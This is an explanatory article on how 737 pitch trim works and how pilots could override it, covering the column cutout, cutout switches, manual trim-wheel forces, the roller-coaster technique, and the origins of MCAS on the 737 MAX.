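# Override pathways and manual trim authority on the Boeing 737 MAX

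## How 737 pitch trim works, and how pilots could stop it before the MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a twin-engine airliner, the fourth generation of a design that dates from the 1960s. A Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), reported in its review of the aircraft that false data from a single sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on both flights. This software pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

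Pilots of earlier 737s, including the MAX's predecessor, the 737 NG (Next Generation, the -600 to -900 models), could stop unwanted nose-down stabilizer movement in four ways. They could pull the control column, press a pair of thumb switches, throw two cutout switches or grab a hand-cranked wheel beside the seat. The MAX kept all four controls, but pulling the column no longer stopped trim that came from MCAS.

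### Elevator and stabilizer

Two surfaces at the tail of the 737 control its pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. The first is the elevator, a hinged surface along the rear edge of the stabilizer. When a pilot pulls the control column back, the elevator swings up, the air pushes the tail down and the nose rises. According to Boeing's *737 Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2007), either of two hydraulic systems can power the elevator, and if both fail, the pilots can still move it through cables, with more force.

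The whole stabilizer also moves, pivoting on a hinge at the back while a jackscrew (a long threaded rod) raises or lowers the front. An airliner's tail normally pushes downward to balance the weight ahead of the wing's lift. Raising the stabilizer's leading edge weakens that push, so the nose drops, and lowering it brings the nose up. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing avionics supervisor, writes on his site Satcom Guru that the stabilizer can move between 4.2 degrees leading edge up and 12.9 degrees leading edge down, a range of about 17 degrees. Pilots read its position on a scale from 0 to about 17 trim units, each equal to one degree. Lower numbers mean more nose-down trim, and 4 is neutral.

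Pilots use the elevator to manoeuvre and the stabilizer to keep the aircraft balanced as its speed, flaps, thrust and fuel load change during a flight. Without an adjustable stabilizer, the pilot would have to push or pull on the column for as long as an imbalance lasted. Trimming means setting the stabilizer so that the aircraft holds its pitch with no force on the column. Fast jets also need an adjustable stabilizer because, near the speed of sound, shock waves move the wing's lift rearward, which tips the nose down, and can weaken the elevator at the same time. Chuck Yeager, the first pilot to fly faster than sound, credited the movable stabilizer of his X-1 with making this possible.

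The stabilizer and elevator can oppose each other. If the stabilizer sits a couple of units too far nose-down, the pilot can still fly level by pulling the column back, but this uses up part of the elevator's travel. This condition is called a mistrim. Each further unit uses more of that travel, leaving less for climbing, levelling off or pulling out of a dive. With enough nose-down stabilizer, the elevator reaches its stop and the nose goes down anyway. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, or JATR (2019), a panel that the FAA convened with nine other aviation authorities, wrote of the stabilizer's potential "to overpower the elevator". The FAA describes a mistrim on the accident flights that the crews could not counter with the elevator alone.

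A mistrim uses up elevator travel, and the pilot also needs strength to counter it. Hydraulics move the elevator, so the pilot does not feel the air load on it directly. A device called the elevator feel computer simulates that load by metering hydraulic pressure against the column, from 180 pounds per square inch up to 1,400. The pressure rises with airspeed, so a pilot countering a mistrim in a fast aircraft has to keep pulling against a heavy column.

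Boeing's engineers put a version of this bookkeeping into the autopilot. As Lemme describes it at Satcom Guru, the autopilot works out a ratio:

elevator ratio = elevator movement it is commanding ÷ elevator movement available to it

If the ratio stays between 10 and 25 percent for a set time, the autopilot moves the stabilizer to take over the load, and it stops once the ratio falls below 2 percent. This leaves the elevator close to neutral, with nearly all its travel available. In one incident on an older 737-300, a circuit breaker popped, the autopilot's trim actuator stopped working, and the autopilot "ran out of elevator authority" (Satcom Guru, 2019). The pilot disconnected the autopilot and flew on by hand without further incident.

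### What the pilot can reach

According to Lemme's separate circuit study at Satcom Guru, the trim wheel has the highest priority, followed by electric trim from the thumb switches and then automatic trim.

Cables connect the jackscrew to a trim wheel beside each pilot, on either side of the centre console. The wheels spin whenever the trim motor moves the stabilizer, in plain view of both pilots. According to Boeing, grasping the wheel will stop the stabilizer, and turning it can override the motor. A clutch makes this possible. When a crew had a seized trim motor, a Boeing representative explained that they would have needed to push the wheel hard enough to overcome the normal friction and make the clutch slip, according to an account on Satcom Guru. Boeing also warns in its manual that turning the wheel by hand can take more effort in some flight conditions, which later became a serious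 problem.

Pilots usually trim with the thumb switches on the outboard side of each control wheel, which run the same motor. Each pilot's switch is two switches side by side, and the motor runs only if both close. Pressing them also disengages the autopilot. The paired design followed the 1961 crash of a Sabena Boeing 707 near Brussels. Belgian and American officials disagreed about the accident but agreed that the trim switch needed changing, because a single switch could jam and drive the stabilizer to its limit. According to Lemme at Satcom Guru, Boeing then split the switch so that both halves would have to jam at the same time for this to happen.

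Electric trim is deliberately slow, which limits how far the stabilizer can move before a pilot reacts to unwanted trim. With the flaps up, it moves the stabilizer 0.2 degrees per second, a figure JATR took from the certification of the MAX. One certification test evaluates how an aircraft handles after three seconds of unwanted trim, by which time the pilot is assumed to have reacted. At this rate, the stabilizer moves 0.6 degrees in three seconds. The motor runs faster with the flaps out, when the aircraft is flying slowly and the tail has less effect.

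There are also stops on how far each kind of trim can go. Boeing gives these limits for the 737-800, in trim units:

| Source of trim | Nose-down limit, flaps up | Nose-down limit, flaps out | Nose-up limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb switches | 3.95 | 0.05 | 14.5 |
| Automatic trim | 0.05 | 0.05 | 14.5 |
| Trim wheel | -0.20 | -0.20 | 16.9 |

With the flaps up, a jammed thumb switch could move the stabilizer nose-down only to about its neutral position, a limit Lemme interprets as a deliberate safeguard against runaways. Automatic trim could move the stabilizer almost four units further, close to the end of its travel. Pilots could still bring it back with the thumb switches, because the nose-down limit does not block nose-up commands.

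Switches at the base of the control system detect when the control column has gone well forward or well aft, and they interrupt any trim command that works against the pilot's push or pull. This function is called the column cutout. The column does not move the stabilizer itself. The remaining controls are the two cutout switches on the centre console, which disconnect trim commands altogether.

### Trim that no pilot commands

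The 737 has two flight control computers, and either can send commands to the trim motor. When the autopilot is on, they trim to keep the elevator near neutral. When it is off, they run the Speed Trim System, which Boeing introduced on the 737 Classic, the generation before the NG.

The Speed Trim System is designed to make the aircraft feel stable. US rules require that a pilot must pull on the column to fly slower than the trimmed speed and push to fly faster, so that the force on the column tends to return the aircraft to that speed. On a 737, these forces are too weak when thrust is high, the load is light and the centre of gravity is far back. The Speed Trim System makes up the difference by moving the stabilizer nose-down as the aircraft slows and nose-up as it speeds up. This is the opposite of how a pilot would trim to stay level, so a pilot who keeps flying slowly has to pull harder.

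According to Boeing, the system operates only when the autopilot is off, at least ten seconds have passed since takeoff and at least five seconds have passed since a pilot last released the thumb switches. It works at full strength from 100 knots to Mach 0.60 and fades to nothing by Mach 0.68. It operates most often during takeoffs, climbs and go-arounds, so a pilot hand-flying a 737 departure will see the trim wheel turn by itself in short bursts on normal flights. This makes the wheel's movement a weaker warning of a fault than it would be if the wheel never moved uncommanded. Yet Boeing reasoned that pilots would readily recognize unintended trim from the movement of the wheel, a change in flight path or heavier column forces, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency.

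The NG added a stronger form of automatic nose-down trim for use near a stall, when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. European regulators insisted on it after the FAA had certified the aircraft, and it arrived in an October 1998 software release. Lemme explains at Satcom Guru that ordinary Speed Trim moves the stabilizer by set increments, while this function keeps trimming nose-down until the stabilizer reaches its limit or the pilot pulls the column back to the cutout position. Automatic nose-down trim at a high angle of attack therefore existed before the MAX, but NG pilots could still stop it by pulling back firmly enough on the column.

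Automatic trim can also go badly wrong when the computer has not failed. On 26 December 2012, a Norwegian Air Shuttle 737-800 was approaching Kittilä in Finland when frozen de-icing fluid jammed the mechanism that moves its elevators. The elevators no longer responded properly to the autopilot, and the stabilizer ran nose-up for 12 seconds instead of the usual few. The nose rose, the speed dropped, the autothrottle added full power, and the engines, which hang below the wing, pushed the nose up further. The aircraft came close to stalling. Norwegian investigators concluded that the active flight control computer had functioned as intended.

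### A nose-down command on its way to the motor

In a study at Satcom Guru, Lemme traces each command through the wiring. He worked from maintenance manuals and warns that he may have misread some features, but his account agrees with Boeing's manual on the main points.

When a pilot presses the thumb switches nose-down, one switch sends an arming signal and the other sends the direction. Both signals start from the same 28-volt supply and pass through the column cutout switches, then through the cutout switch for electric trim. The arming signal then closes two relays. One connects the motor to its power, and the other lets the direction signal through. The direction signal must still pass a limit switch, which depends on the flap position, before the motor turns. A single stray voltage is not enough to move the stabilizer, because without the arming signal the motor has no power and the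 direction signal has no path.

A nose-down command from a flight control computer takes a parallel route:

1. The computer sends an arming signal and a nose-down signal, and with the flaps out it also selects the faster motor speed.
2. The arming and nose-down signals pass through the column switching module, the unit that holds the column cutout switches.
3. They pass through the cutout switch for automatic trim.
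4. The nose-down signal passes a limit switch, which opens when the stabilizer reaches the end of its permitted travel.
5. The motor turns the jackscrew and the trim wheels spin.

When a pilot pulls the column, the switching module interrupts this chain at the second step in two ways. It disconnects the arming signal for as long as the computer is commanding nose-down trim, and it signals the computer to suppress that command. A nose-up command would still get through, since it helps a pilot who is pulling.

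Pressing the thumb switches interrupts the computer's arming signal at the same place, so the second-ranked control overrides the third. Lemme could not establish how the NG's single motor responds to every conflict between the two when something has failed. The cutout switch breaks the chain at the third step, and a hand on the trim wheel holds the machinery still at the fifth.

The column cutout deserves the most attention because the pilot can trigger it without diagnosing the fault. If a fault drives the stabilizer nose-down while a pilot is hand-flying an NG, the pilot will naturally pull back on the column, and keep pulling as it grows heavier. Pulling far enough stops the trim, even if the pilot doesn't know that the stabilizer caused the dive, which computer is at fault, or where the cutout switches are.

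Under the US certification rule on automatic flight control systems, pilots may initially counter a failure by moving the flight controls "in the normal sense". The NTSB reports that Boeing likewise assumed, for all its models, that crews would recognize an uncommanded input and override it with the controls, without needing a specific procedure. This was a reasonable assumption about runaway trim on the NG, because the wiring made a normal pull on the control column counter the failure.

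The column cutout has limits. It stops the stabilizer but does not move it back, so a pilot who stops a runaway at two units of mistrim must still hold the column against those two units. If the pilot eases the column forward again, past the switch, the blocked command can resume. The cutout can also block trim that would help. When a Tatarstan Airlines 737-500 crashed during a go-around at Kazan in November 2013, its speed was building rapidly and the Speed Trim System would have moved the stabilizer nose-up. The crew had pushed the column so far forward that the cutout blocked this trim, "as per design" in the words of the accident report, which Lemme quotes at Satcom Guru.

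Near a stall, the NG makes the aft cutout harder to reach. A valve raises the hydraulic pressure behind the column's artificial feel, which increases the pull needed to as much as four times normal. Boeing designed it this way so that a pilot pulling the aircraft into a stall would not easily switch off the trim meant to prevent it. Separate sets of computers control the heavier column and the nose-down trim, so one can activate falsely without the other. But a false stall reading from a sensor could make the column heavier just when the pilot had good reason to pull, although a hard enough pull would still trigger the cutout.

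If a column switch failed and blocked trim that the pilot wanted, the pilot could bypass it with another switch, labelled STAB TRIM OVERRIDE. According to Boeing, electric trim then worked whatever the position of the column.

### Two cutout switches and one checklist

The early 737s had two trim actuators, one for the pilots' electric trim and one for the autopilot, each with its own cutout switch. On the NG, Boeing merged the two actuators into one but kept both switches and separate wiring for the two kinds of command. The switches were labelled MAIN ELECT and AUTOPILOT on the NG's centre console.

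Each switch worked as labeled. With only the AUTOPILOT switch at CUTOUT, neither the autopilot nor the Speed Trim System could move the stabilizer, but the thumb switches still worked. With only MAIN ELECT at CUTOUT, a jammed thumb switch could not move the stabilizer, and automatic trim remained available. An NG crew who suspected the computers could therefore disable automatic trim and still use the motor to return the stabilizer to the correct position.

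No published procedure told pilots to throw only one of the two cutout switches, and the runaway stabilizer checklist, which they learn by heart, had them throw both. A pilot posted the 737 NG version in a forum thread, *B737 RUNAWAY STABILIZER NNC* (2019), eleven days after the Ethiopian crash. The crew first holds the control column firmly, disengages the autopilot, and controls pitch with the column and electric trim as needed. They then disengage the autothrottle. If the runaway stops, the autopilot caused it, and the crew leaves the autopilot off. If the runaway continues, they move both cutout switches to CUTOUT, and if that fails, someone grasps the trim wheel and holds it.

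This is a pilot's transcription, as are the other copies in circulation, but they agree that the crew throws both switches. The Airline Pilots, a reference site, gives a slightly shorter version with the word "both" in the same place. In a later wording, on the page *boeing 737 memory items runaway stabilizer*, the instruction to use electric trim to reduce the column forces is plainer, and the crew still throws both switches before anyone grasps the wheel. Lemme thinks isolating the automatic side would have been a better option than falling back on the trim wheel, but concedes at Satcom Guru that there had been no procedure for it.

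The NG's wiring gave crews a choice that Boeing removed when it later redesigned the switches. However, an NG crew who followed the checklist to the letter gave up that choice, along with electric trim, and people who argue about the MAX often leave this out. An NG pilot who knew the system well and had time to think could improvise instead.

The likely reason for throwing both switches is that the crew can't easily tell which one they need. The autopilot is already off by the time they reach for the switches, but the trim wheel looks the same whether the fault is in the pilots' own electric trim, Speed Trim, or the motor or its wiring. Throwing both takes a second and stops either kind of false command. Choosing one would require a diagnosis during an emergency, and the mistrim would keep growing if the crew guessed wrong.

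Throwing the cutout switches also disables electric trim, the crew's fastest means of correcting the mistrim. JATR noted that Boeing's assumptions and validation tests treated electric trim as the primary means of stopping a runaway, ahead of the cutout switches. The order of the steps therefore matters a good deal. If the crew first trims back to balance with the thumb switches and then throws the cutout switches, the aircraft flies normally and the stabilizer stays put. If the crew throws the cutout switches first, the stabilizer stays mistrimmed until someone turns the trim wheel by hand.

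## Turning the trim wheel by hand: the forces, and what pilots were taught from 1961

A 737 crew that has thrown both cutout switches can still move the stabilizer by turning the trim wheel by hand. The wheel needs no electricity, but the pilots have to supply all the force. It is hardest to turn when the stabilizer is badly out of position, the aircraft is flying fast and a pilot is holding the nose up with the column. By 1961, Boeing was describing a technique for overcoming this difficulty to 707 pilots, and it later taught the same technique on early 737s. Its manuals for later models kept very little of this instruction.

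### From the handle to the jackscrew

Each trim wheel has a fold-out handle for cranking. Pilots should move both cutout switches to CUTOUT before unfolding it, according to Boeing's *737-300/400/500 Flight Crew Training Manual* (1999), which covers the 737 Classic. Otherwise, the handle could hurt someone if the motor spun the wheel.

In the forum thread *Boeing 737 trim wheels* (2010), a former maintenance worker described the rest of the path from memory. The wheel turns a chain, which drives a cable from beneath the cockpit pedestal. The cable turns a drum, which drives a gearbox that turns the jackscrew. According to Boeing's operations manual, two independent brake systems hold the stabilizer in position. Pilots can therefore crank in short bursts without the stabilizer slipping back between them.

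If friction is ignored, the force needed at the handle follows from the work done in one turn of the wheel:

F = J × p ÷ (2πr)

Here F is the force on the handle, J is the load on the jackscrew, p is how far the stabilizer's front edge moves in one turn of the wheel, and r is the distance from the handle to the centre of the wheel. Lower gearing reduces p and therefore the force, but requires more turns. A smaller wheel reduces r, which increases the force. With the same gearing, a handle 10 percent closer to the centre requires 11 percent more force.

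Photographs published by Moon of Alabama (2019), a political blog, show that the trim wheels are visibly smaller in the NG cockpit than in the 737-200. The blog says the panels for the flight management computers would not fit on the centre console beside the old wheels. The tail also grew, from roughly 29 to 33 square metres, or about 14 percent, according to a participant in the forum thread *737 Stuck Manual Trim Technique*. Another participant replied that a larger tail keeps the overall balance of forces but can make the individual forces higher. Both changes would tend to make the wheel harder to turn, though a blog and a forum are weak evidence for the dimensions.

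Boeing's description of the stabilizer in the operations manual does not give the number of wheel turns per trim unit, but the motor's speed gives some idea of the work involved. At the rates in Ready For Takeoff Podcast's *RFT 375*, a four-unit correction with the thumb switches takes 20 seconds with the flaps up and 10 seconds with them down. The wheel and the motor turn the same jackscrew, so a pilot making that correction by hand has to turn the wheel as many times as the motor would.

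The podcast gives a much lower speed for the autopilot's trim, 0.09 units per second with the flaps up. At that rate, a runaway would take about 44 seconds to produce four units of mistrim, so the crew would have a fair amount of time to stop it before they needed the wheel.

Two pilots can crank together. A Boeing instructor guide from November 1975, which a pilot transcribed in the forum thread *The Roller Coaster technique in Boeing 737's*, describes the two handles as 90 degrees apart for a "two-man effort". One pilot's handle is therefore in a good position to push or pull when the other's is in a poor one. Cranking together is difficult because someone also has to hold the control column.

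### Why pulling the column makes the wheel heavier

Peter Lemme analyzes the loads in *Trim Cutout with Severe Out-of-Trim Stabilizer can be difficult to recover* (Satcom Guru, 2019). He places the stabilizer's pivot about a third of the way back along the horizontal tail, with the jackscrew at the front and the elevator well behind the pivot. Because the tail is swept back, much of its surface lies behind even a hinge at the rear of its inner end.

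The tail therefore works like a seesaw. When the air pushes down on the part behind the pivot, the front tries to rise, and the jackscrew has to hold it down. Counting downward forces as positive, the moments about the pivot balance when:

J × c = S × a + E × b

S is the force on the stabilizer, acting at a distance a behind the pivot. E is the extra force from deflecting the elevator, acting at a greater distance b behind the pivot. J is the force the jackscrew must apply, at a distance c ahead of the pivot, to hold the front of the stabilizer down.

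To trim nose-up, the pilot cranks the front of the stabilizer down. A positive J means the air is pushing the front up, so the pilot must crank against it, while a negative J means the air is pushing it down, which makes cranking easier.

When the stabilizer has run nose-down to the automatic trim limit, the air pushes up on it in Lemme's diagrams, so S is negative. With the column released, J is also negative, and the wheel should turn fairly easily in the direction the pilot needs. But the pilot can't release the column, because the nose would drop. Pulling the column back raises the elevator, which adds a large downward force far behind the pivot. J becomes positive, and the pilot cranking the wheel has to work against the load the other pilot creates by pulling.

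It may seem that the two forces should cancel, since one pushes the tail up and the other pushes it down. They do partly cancel as far as the aircraft's balance is concerned, which is how the pilot keeps the nose level. At the jackscrew they do not, because the elevator acts further from the pivot. If level flight needs a total downward force T, then S + E = T, and substituting for S gives:

J = [T × a + E × (b − a)] ÷ c

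The first term is the load in ordinary trimmed flight, and the second grows with every bit of balancing work that moves from the stabilizer to the elevator. Made-up numbers show the effect. Let a = 1, b = 3, c = 2 and T = 2:

| Situation | Stabilizer force S | Elevator force E | Jackscrew load J |
|---|---|---|---|
| In trim, column neutral | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistrimmed nose-down, column pulled to stay level | −2 | 4 | 5 |
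| Same mistrim, column released | −2 | 0 | −1 |

With these numbers, pulling the column to stay level raises the load to five times its in-trim value, and releasing the column reduces it to zero.

The Air Current (2019), an aviation news site that interviewed Lemme, first reported that the stabilizer and elevator forces combined to keep the jackscrew from turning. It later corrected the article to attribute the problem to the elevator alone. Lemme also redrew his diagrams after a reader pointed out that most of the swept tail lies behind the hinge.

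The same reader raised an objection that the simple model cannot settle. The wing deflects air downward onto the tail, so the stabilizer may still push down even when it is set well nose-down. Lemme adopted this view, but later returned to assuming that air flows along the fuselage when the flaps are up. If the reader is right, S stays positive, and releasing the column reduces the load but does not make it help turn the wheel.

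The model also leaves out friction in the cables, gearbox and screw, and any bending of the tail. It assumes steady flight, although pitching changes the angle at which the air meets the tail. It omits blowdown, in which the air load overcomes the hydraulic actuators and pushes the elevator back toward neutral. It also omits the linkage that shifts the elevator's neutral position slightly nose-down as the stabilizer moves nose-down. According to Lemme, this shift makes nose-up cranking easier once the column is free. His drawings are of the NG, though he believed they also represented the MAX.

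The model shows which way the load acts and why it grows, but not how many pounds of force the handle requires, which regulators had to measure after the accidents. In an informal demonstration consistent with the model, the YouTube channel Mentour Pilot worked with the news site Leeham News in April 2019 to set up a nose-down mistrim in an NG simulator while one pilot held the column back. The Air Current reported that the first officer could barely turn the wheel and was nearly out of breath. This shows how hard the simulator's wheel was to turn, but the aircraft's may differ.

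### What airspeed does to the load

The force of the air on a surface is:

force = ½ × air density × speed² × area × coefficient

The coefficient depends on the angle of the surface to the air. If the stabilizer and elevator keep the same deflections, only the speed term changes. Increasing speed from 250 to 340 knots multiplies the load by (340 ÷ 250)², or about 1.85. Pilots read indicated airspeed, which already reflects air density, so the comparison holds approximately at any altitude.

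As airspeed rises, every force in the moment balance grows by the same factor, and so does the load on the jackscrew. Ignoring friction, a trim wheel that took 40 pounds of force to turn at 250 knots would take 74 pounds at 340. The pilot must also pull harder on the column. The stabilizer's force grows along with the elevator's, so a given mistrim takes about the same elevator deflection at both speeds, but the artificial feel system makes the column heavier at 340 knots.

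Airline pilots had a version of this warning in 1963. That February, Northwest Airlines lost a Boeing 720B, a close relative of the 707. Paul Soderlind, who managed flight research at Northwest, later told its crews in *Jet Turbulence Penetration* (Soderlind, 1963) that an elevator opposing a mistrimmed stabilizer can make trimming by hand "difficult or impossible". He added that they would remember this from their training in runaway stabilizer procedures, so at least one airline was already teaching it.

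Soderlind also explained that the load could stall the electric trim drive. On the 720B, this might take upwards of four units of mistrim at around 250 knots, but as little as one unit at high speed. He warned that aircraft varied too much for firm numbers, but his estimates match the square law quite well. If four units stall the drive at 250 knots, the same load occurs with 1.1 units at 470 knots, a speed both dives in his bulletin exceeded.

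### The unloading technique

Holding the nose up and cranking the wheel work against each other when the pilots do both at once. The unloading technique, which pilots call the roller coaster, has them take turns. Boeing set it out in its 737-200 pilot training manual of February 1982, which Lemme reproduces in part at Satcom Guru. For a stabilizer that is too far nose-down, it works like this:

1. The pilots pull the column until the nose is well above the horizon.
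2. They slowly relax the pull. The elevator moves back toward neutral, and most of the load on the jackscrew goes with it.
3. The nose starts to fall, and a pilot cranks the wheel nose-up while it falls.
4. They pull the nose up again and repeat the cycle until the aircraft is in trim.

The Air Current compares this to landing a fish. The angler cannot wind the reel while hauling on the rod, so they lean the rod forward and wind in the slack. Each cycle should be easier than the last, because every unit of trim the pilots recover reduces the elevator deflection they need, which makes the column lighter and leaves more elevator for the next pull.

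The aircraft loses height during this technique because the wheel turns easily only in the part of the cycle when the aircraft is free to pitch down. Near sea level, an aircraft descending at 10 degrees loses about 730 feet in ten seconds at 250 knots and 1,000 feet at 340 knots. It then loses more height while the pilots pull out. If they begin with the nose high, the aircraft climbs first, and much of the later descent only offsets that climb.

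If the nose is already low, the pilots may not be able to take the first step of raising it, because that requires spare elevator travel and the mistrim has used some or all of it. Soderlind estimated that four units of mistrim on the 720B used up roughly all the elevator travel, leaving none to recover from a dive. The pilots would then have to relax the column while descending, which would steepen the dive, raise the speed, and increase the load the next time they pulled. The technique therefore works best early, before the mistrim and the speed have built up.

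Boeing's 1975 instructor guide set cautious limits for practising this. The exercise starts at least 5,000 feet above the terrain and at 210 to 280 knots, and the instructor lets the stabilizer go no more than two units out of trim. The Australian pilot who transcribed the guide, who posts as Centaurus, says instructors used the exercise in the aircraft when they had no simulator. A participant in *737 Stuck Manual Trim Technique* gives a figure of 8,000 feet for a simulator crew's recovery, but the report is second-hand and omits the starting speed and mistrim.

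In *The Roller Coaster technique in Boeing 737's*, one pilot who had tried the technique in a simulator warned that relaxing the column could produce zero or negative g, throwing trolleys and anyone without a seat belt into the air. Another, who learned it when converting to the 737-300 in 1998, remembered "a pretty measured affair" that needed no unusual coordination. The accounts probably differ because of how far out of trim the aircraft was and how quickly the pilot relaxed the column. An instructor can choose both, but a crew in an emergency may have little control over them.

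Pilots have more options when the stabilizer is stuck too far nose-up. In the 1982 manual, Boeing told them to slow down, extend the flaps, reduce thrust and bank by 30 degrees or more. Banking tilts the wing's lift sideways and lets the nose come down, so the pilot doesn't have to push as hard on the column. With a nose-down mistrim, banking would make the dive worse.

### What Boeing taught, and what it took out

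The early jets gave Boeing and the airlines good reason to teach this. In February 1959, a Pan American 707 cruising at 35,000 feet slipped into a descending spiral after its autopilot disengaged. The stabilizer had reached its nose-down limit and did not respond to nose-up electric trim. The crew could still move it by hand, which helped them stop the descent at 6,000 feet, according to the FAA's case study *Boeing 720B*.

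In 1963, a Northwest 720B flew into a violent updraft near Miami. Investigators believed that the pilot responded with full nose-down elevator and full nose-down trim. The aircraft dived, and when the pilot tried to bring the stabilizer back, the elevator load stalled the trim motor. The aircraft broke up, killing all 43 people on board. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1965) records that investigators found the jackscrew within 3/32 of an inch of its nose-down stop. The FAA later ordered a reduction in the available nose-down trim.

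Boeing had already published the technique in the May 1961 issue of its *Airliner* magazine, in an article on the 707 that Lemme quotes. Pilots holding a heavy column were to crank in trim as the aircraft changed altitude, correct its attitude with the elevators after a few seconds, and then "relax stick force again and crank in more trim". They were to repeat this until the stabilizer was in the right position.

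D. P. Davies, a British certification test pilot, described an electric version in his 1967 textbook *Handling the Big Jets*. If the stabilizer drive stalls, the pilot keeps the trim button pressed and slowly eases off the stick force so that the motor can move the stabilizer again. Davies also explained why this kind of aircraft has the problem, in a passage that a participant copied into Mr Optimistic's thread *Pitch Authority* (2010). A movable stabilizer does most of the balancing, so designers can fit a smaller elevator than on a fixed tail. This smaller elevator is less effective on its own, including when it has to oppose the stabilizer.

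Lemme writes that the 737's trim motor is designed not to stall even under a severe mistrim. This removed the failure that Davies described, but it did not make the trim wheel easier to turn by hand. The difference in strength between the motor and a pilot therefore matters a great deal once the crew has thrown both cutout switches and must trim manually.

Boeing taught the unloading technique, or roller coaster, on the early 737s as a last resort. In the 1975 guide, instructors first had pilots try the wheel in the ordinary way, then speed up or slow down until the stabilizer was in trim. The guide lists the roller coaster after these methods and calls it "least desirable". By 1982, the training manual included the full procedure, still only for use if other methods failed. Centaurus recalls practising it in the 737-200 simulator and says it was "considered no big deal".

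The Air Current obtained the original of the 1982 text from an Australian pilot who had also written about it on the pilots' forum PPRuNe. The copies at Satcom Guru and in the forum thread probably come from the same person, so they add little independent evidence. The copies also differ on how far the pilots let the nose drop while cranking, which affects height. In Lemme's copy, which is marked as edited, the nose drops below the horizon. One version in the thread has it drop "to the horizon", and another sets no limit.

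Boeing left the step-by-step procedure out of the training documents for the Classic, the NG and the MAX, according to The Air Current. In the Classic's training manual, as revised in October 2002, Boeing still told crews that heavy air loads might require effort from both pilots, and that in an extreme condition they might have to "aerodynamically relieve the airloads". It also told them to accelerate or decelerate towards the in-trim speed while trying to trim. The NG manual has almost the same wording.

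This wording describes the result pilots need but not how to get it. It does not mention relaxing the column, which few pilots would think to do while the nose is dropping. Centaurus doubts that the average 737 pilot would understand the phrase, especially in a second language.

The advice about speed is also hard to follow. An aircraft with its stabilizer set too far nose-down is in trim at some higher speed, so a crew who took the instruction literally would accelerate. Accelerating reduces the amount of elevator they need, but each remaining degree of deflection produces more load. After a severe runaway, the in-trim speed may also be faster than the aircraft can safely fly. Slowing down reduces the load for a given deflection but takes the aircraft further from trim. Boeing did not explain in this passage which effect matters more.

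There is a reasonable case for Boeing's deletion. Several pilots in the 2026 thread defend it because simulator time is limited. One would rather have spent that time on instrument approaches, where crews were flying serviceable aircraft into the ground, than on the unlikely event that a runaway went unnoticed until the stabilizer reached its stop. Another would double the time spent recognizing and stopping a runaway early, so that crews never needed the roller coaster. NG crews could also normally rely on the column cutout and the thumb switches before they needed the wheel.

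That defence applies more to simulator time than to the manual, where the full procedure had taken only a few sentences. It also depends on crews stopping the runaway early and correcting the mistrim with the motor. A crew who had used the cutout switches with a large mistrim still in place, as the Ethiopian crew did, would have needed to know the technique already.

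## What the MAX design changed, 2011 to 2017

When Boeing designed the MAX, it added MCAS to the 737's trim system, let MCAS keep trimming nose-down while a pilot pulled the column back, and rewired the cutout switches so that pilots could no longer turn off automatic trim without also disabling their thumb switches. Boeing assumed that pilots would stop a false MCAS command quickly, and it tested that assumption in a simulator without most of the warnings that a real sensor failure would set off.

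### Why Boeing added MCAS

By 2011, Airbus had a more fuel-efficient A320 on the way. Boeing believed it did not have time to design a new aircraft to compete, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the NG's engines hung only 17 inches above the ground because the 737 was designed in the 1960s, when passengers usually boarded by stairs. The new engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. The report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, is very critical of Boeing, but it draws on internal company documents and interviews with the programme's managers.

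The new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The effect showed in the wind-up turn, a certification manoeuvre in which the pilot tightens a banked turn by pulling steadily harder on the column. The column should become heavier as the pilot pulls, but on the MAX pilots felt the resistance slacken, which makes it easier to pull too far and stall the wing.

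Boeing considered vortex generators, small metal vanes on the wing, but they did not solve the problem. It then turned to the stabilizer. If the stabilizer moves nose-down while a pilot is holding a high angle of attack, the pilot has to pull the column further back, and with more force, to keep the nose in place. MCAS therefore deliberately created a small mistrim so that the pilot would feel it through the column. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, in a passage the committee quotes, wrote that MCAS used the stabilizer "to change the column force feel, not trim the aircraft".

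The FAA confirms that the MAX would not have met its rules on column forces without MCAS. It would have fallen short only in small parts of the flight envelope where airliners do not normally fly, such as when approaching a stall or pulling hard in a turn. After the accidents, Boeing and the FAA tested how the aircraft stalls and found that its stall behavior met the rules with or without MCAS. The FAA's account supports the criticism that, without MCAS, the column became too light at the edges of the envelope. This is narrower than the criticism from Greg Travis, a software engineer whom the committee quotes, who called the MAX a "dynamically unstable airframe".

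### The original logic

MCAS trimmed the stabilizer nose-down only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully up and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold that varied with Mach number. When the angle of attack fell below the threshold, MCAS returned the stabilizer to its starting position.

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one at a time, switching between them each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS had no second reading to check it against. The sensors sit outside the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 US reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

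Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the stabilizer no more than 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds when both g-force and angle of attack exceeded set thresholds. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. The NTSB's description of the system as delivered lists no g-force condition. A false angle-of-attack reading was therefore enough to activate MCAS in ordinary manual flight with the flaps up.

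The larger movement was needed because aerodynamic force varies with the square of airspeed. At half the speed, the stabilizer must move about 2.4 degrees to produce the same change in force as 0.6 degrees does at full speed. The FAA gives the same general reason for making MCAS commands longer at lower speeds. The increase made sense for the task Boeing had set, but it also made a false command four times as large.

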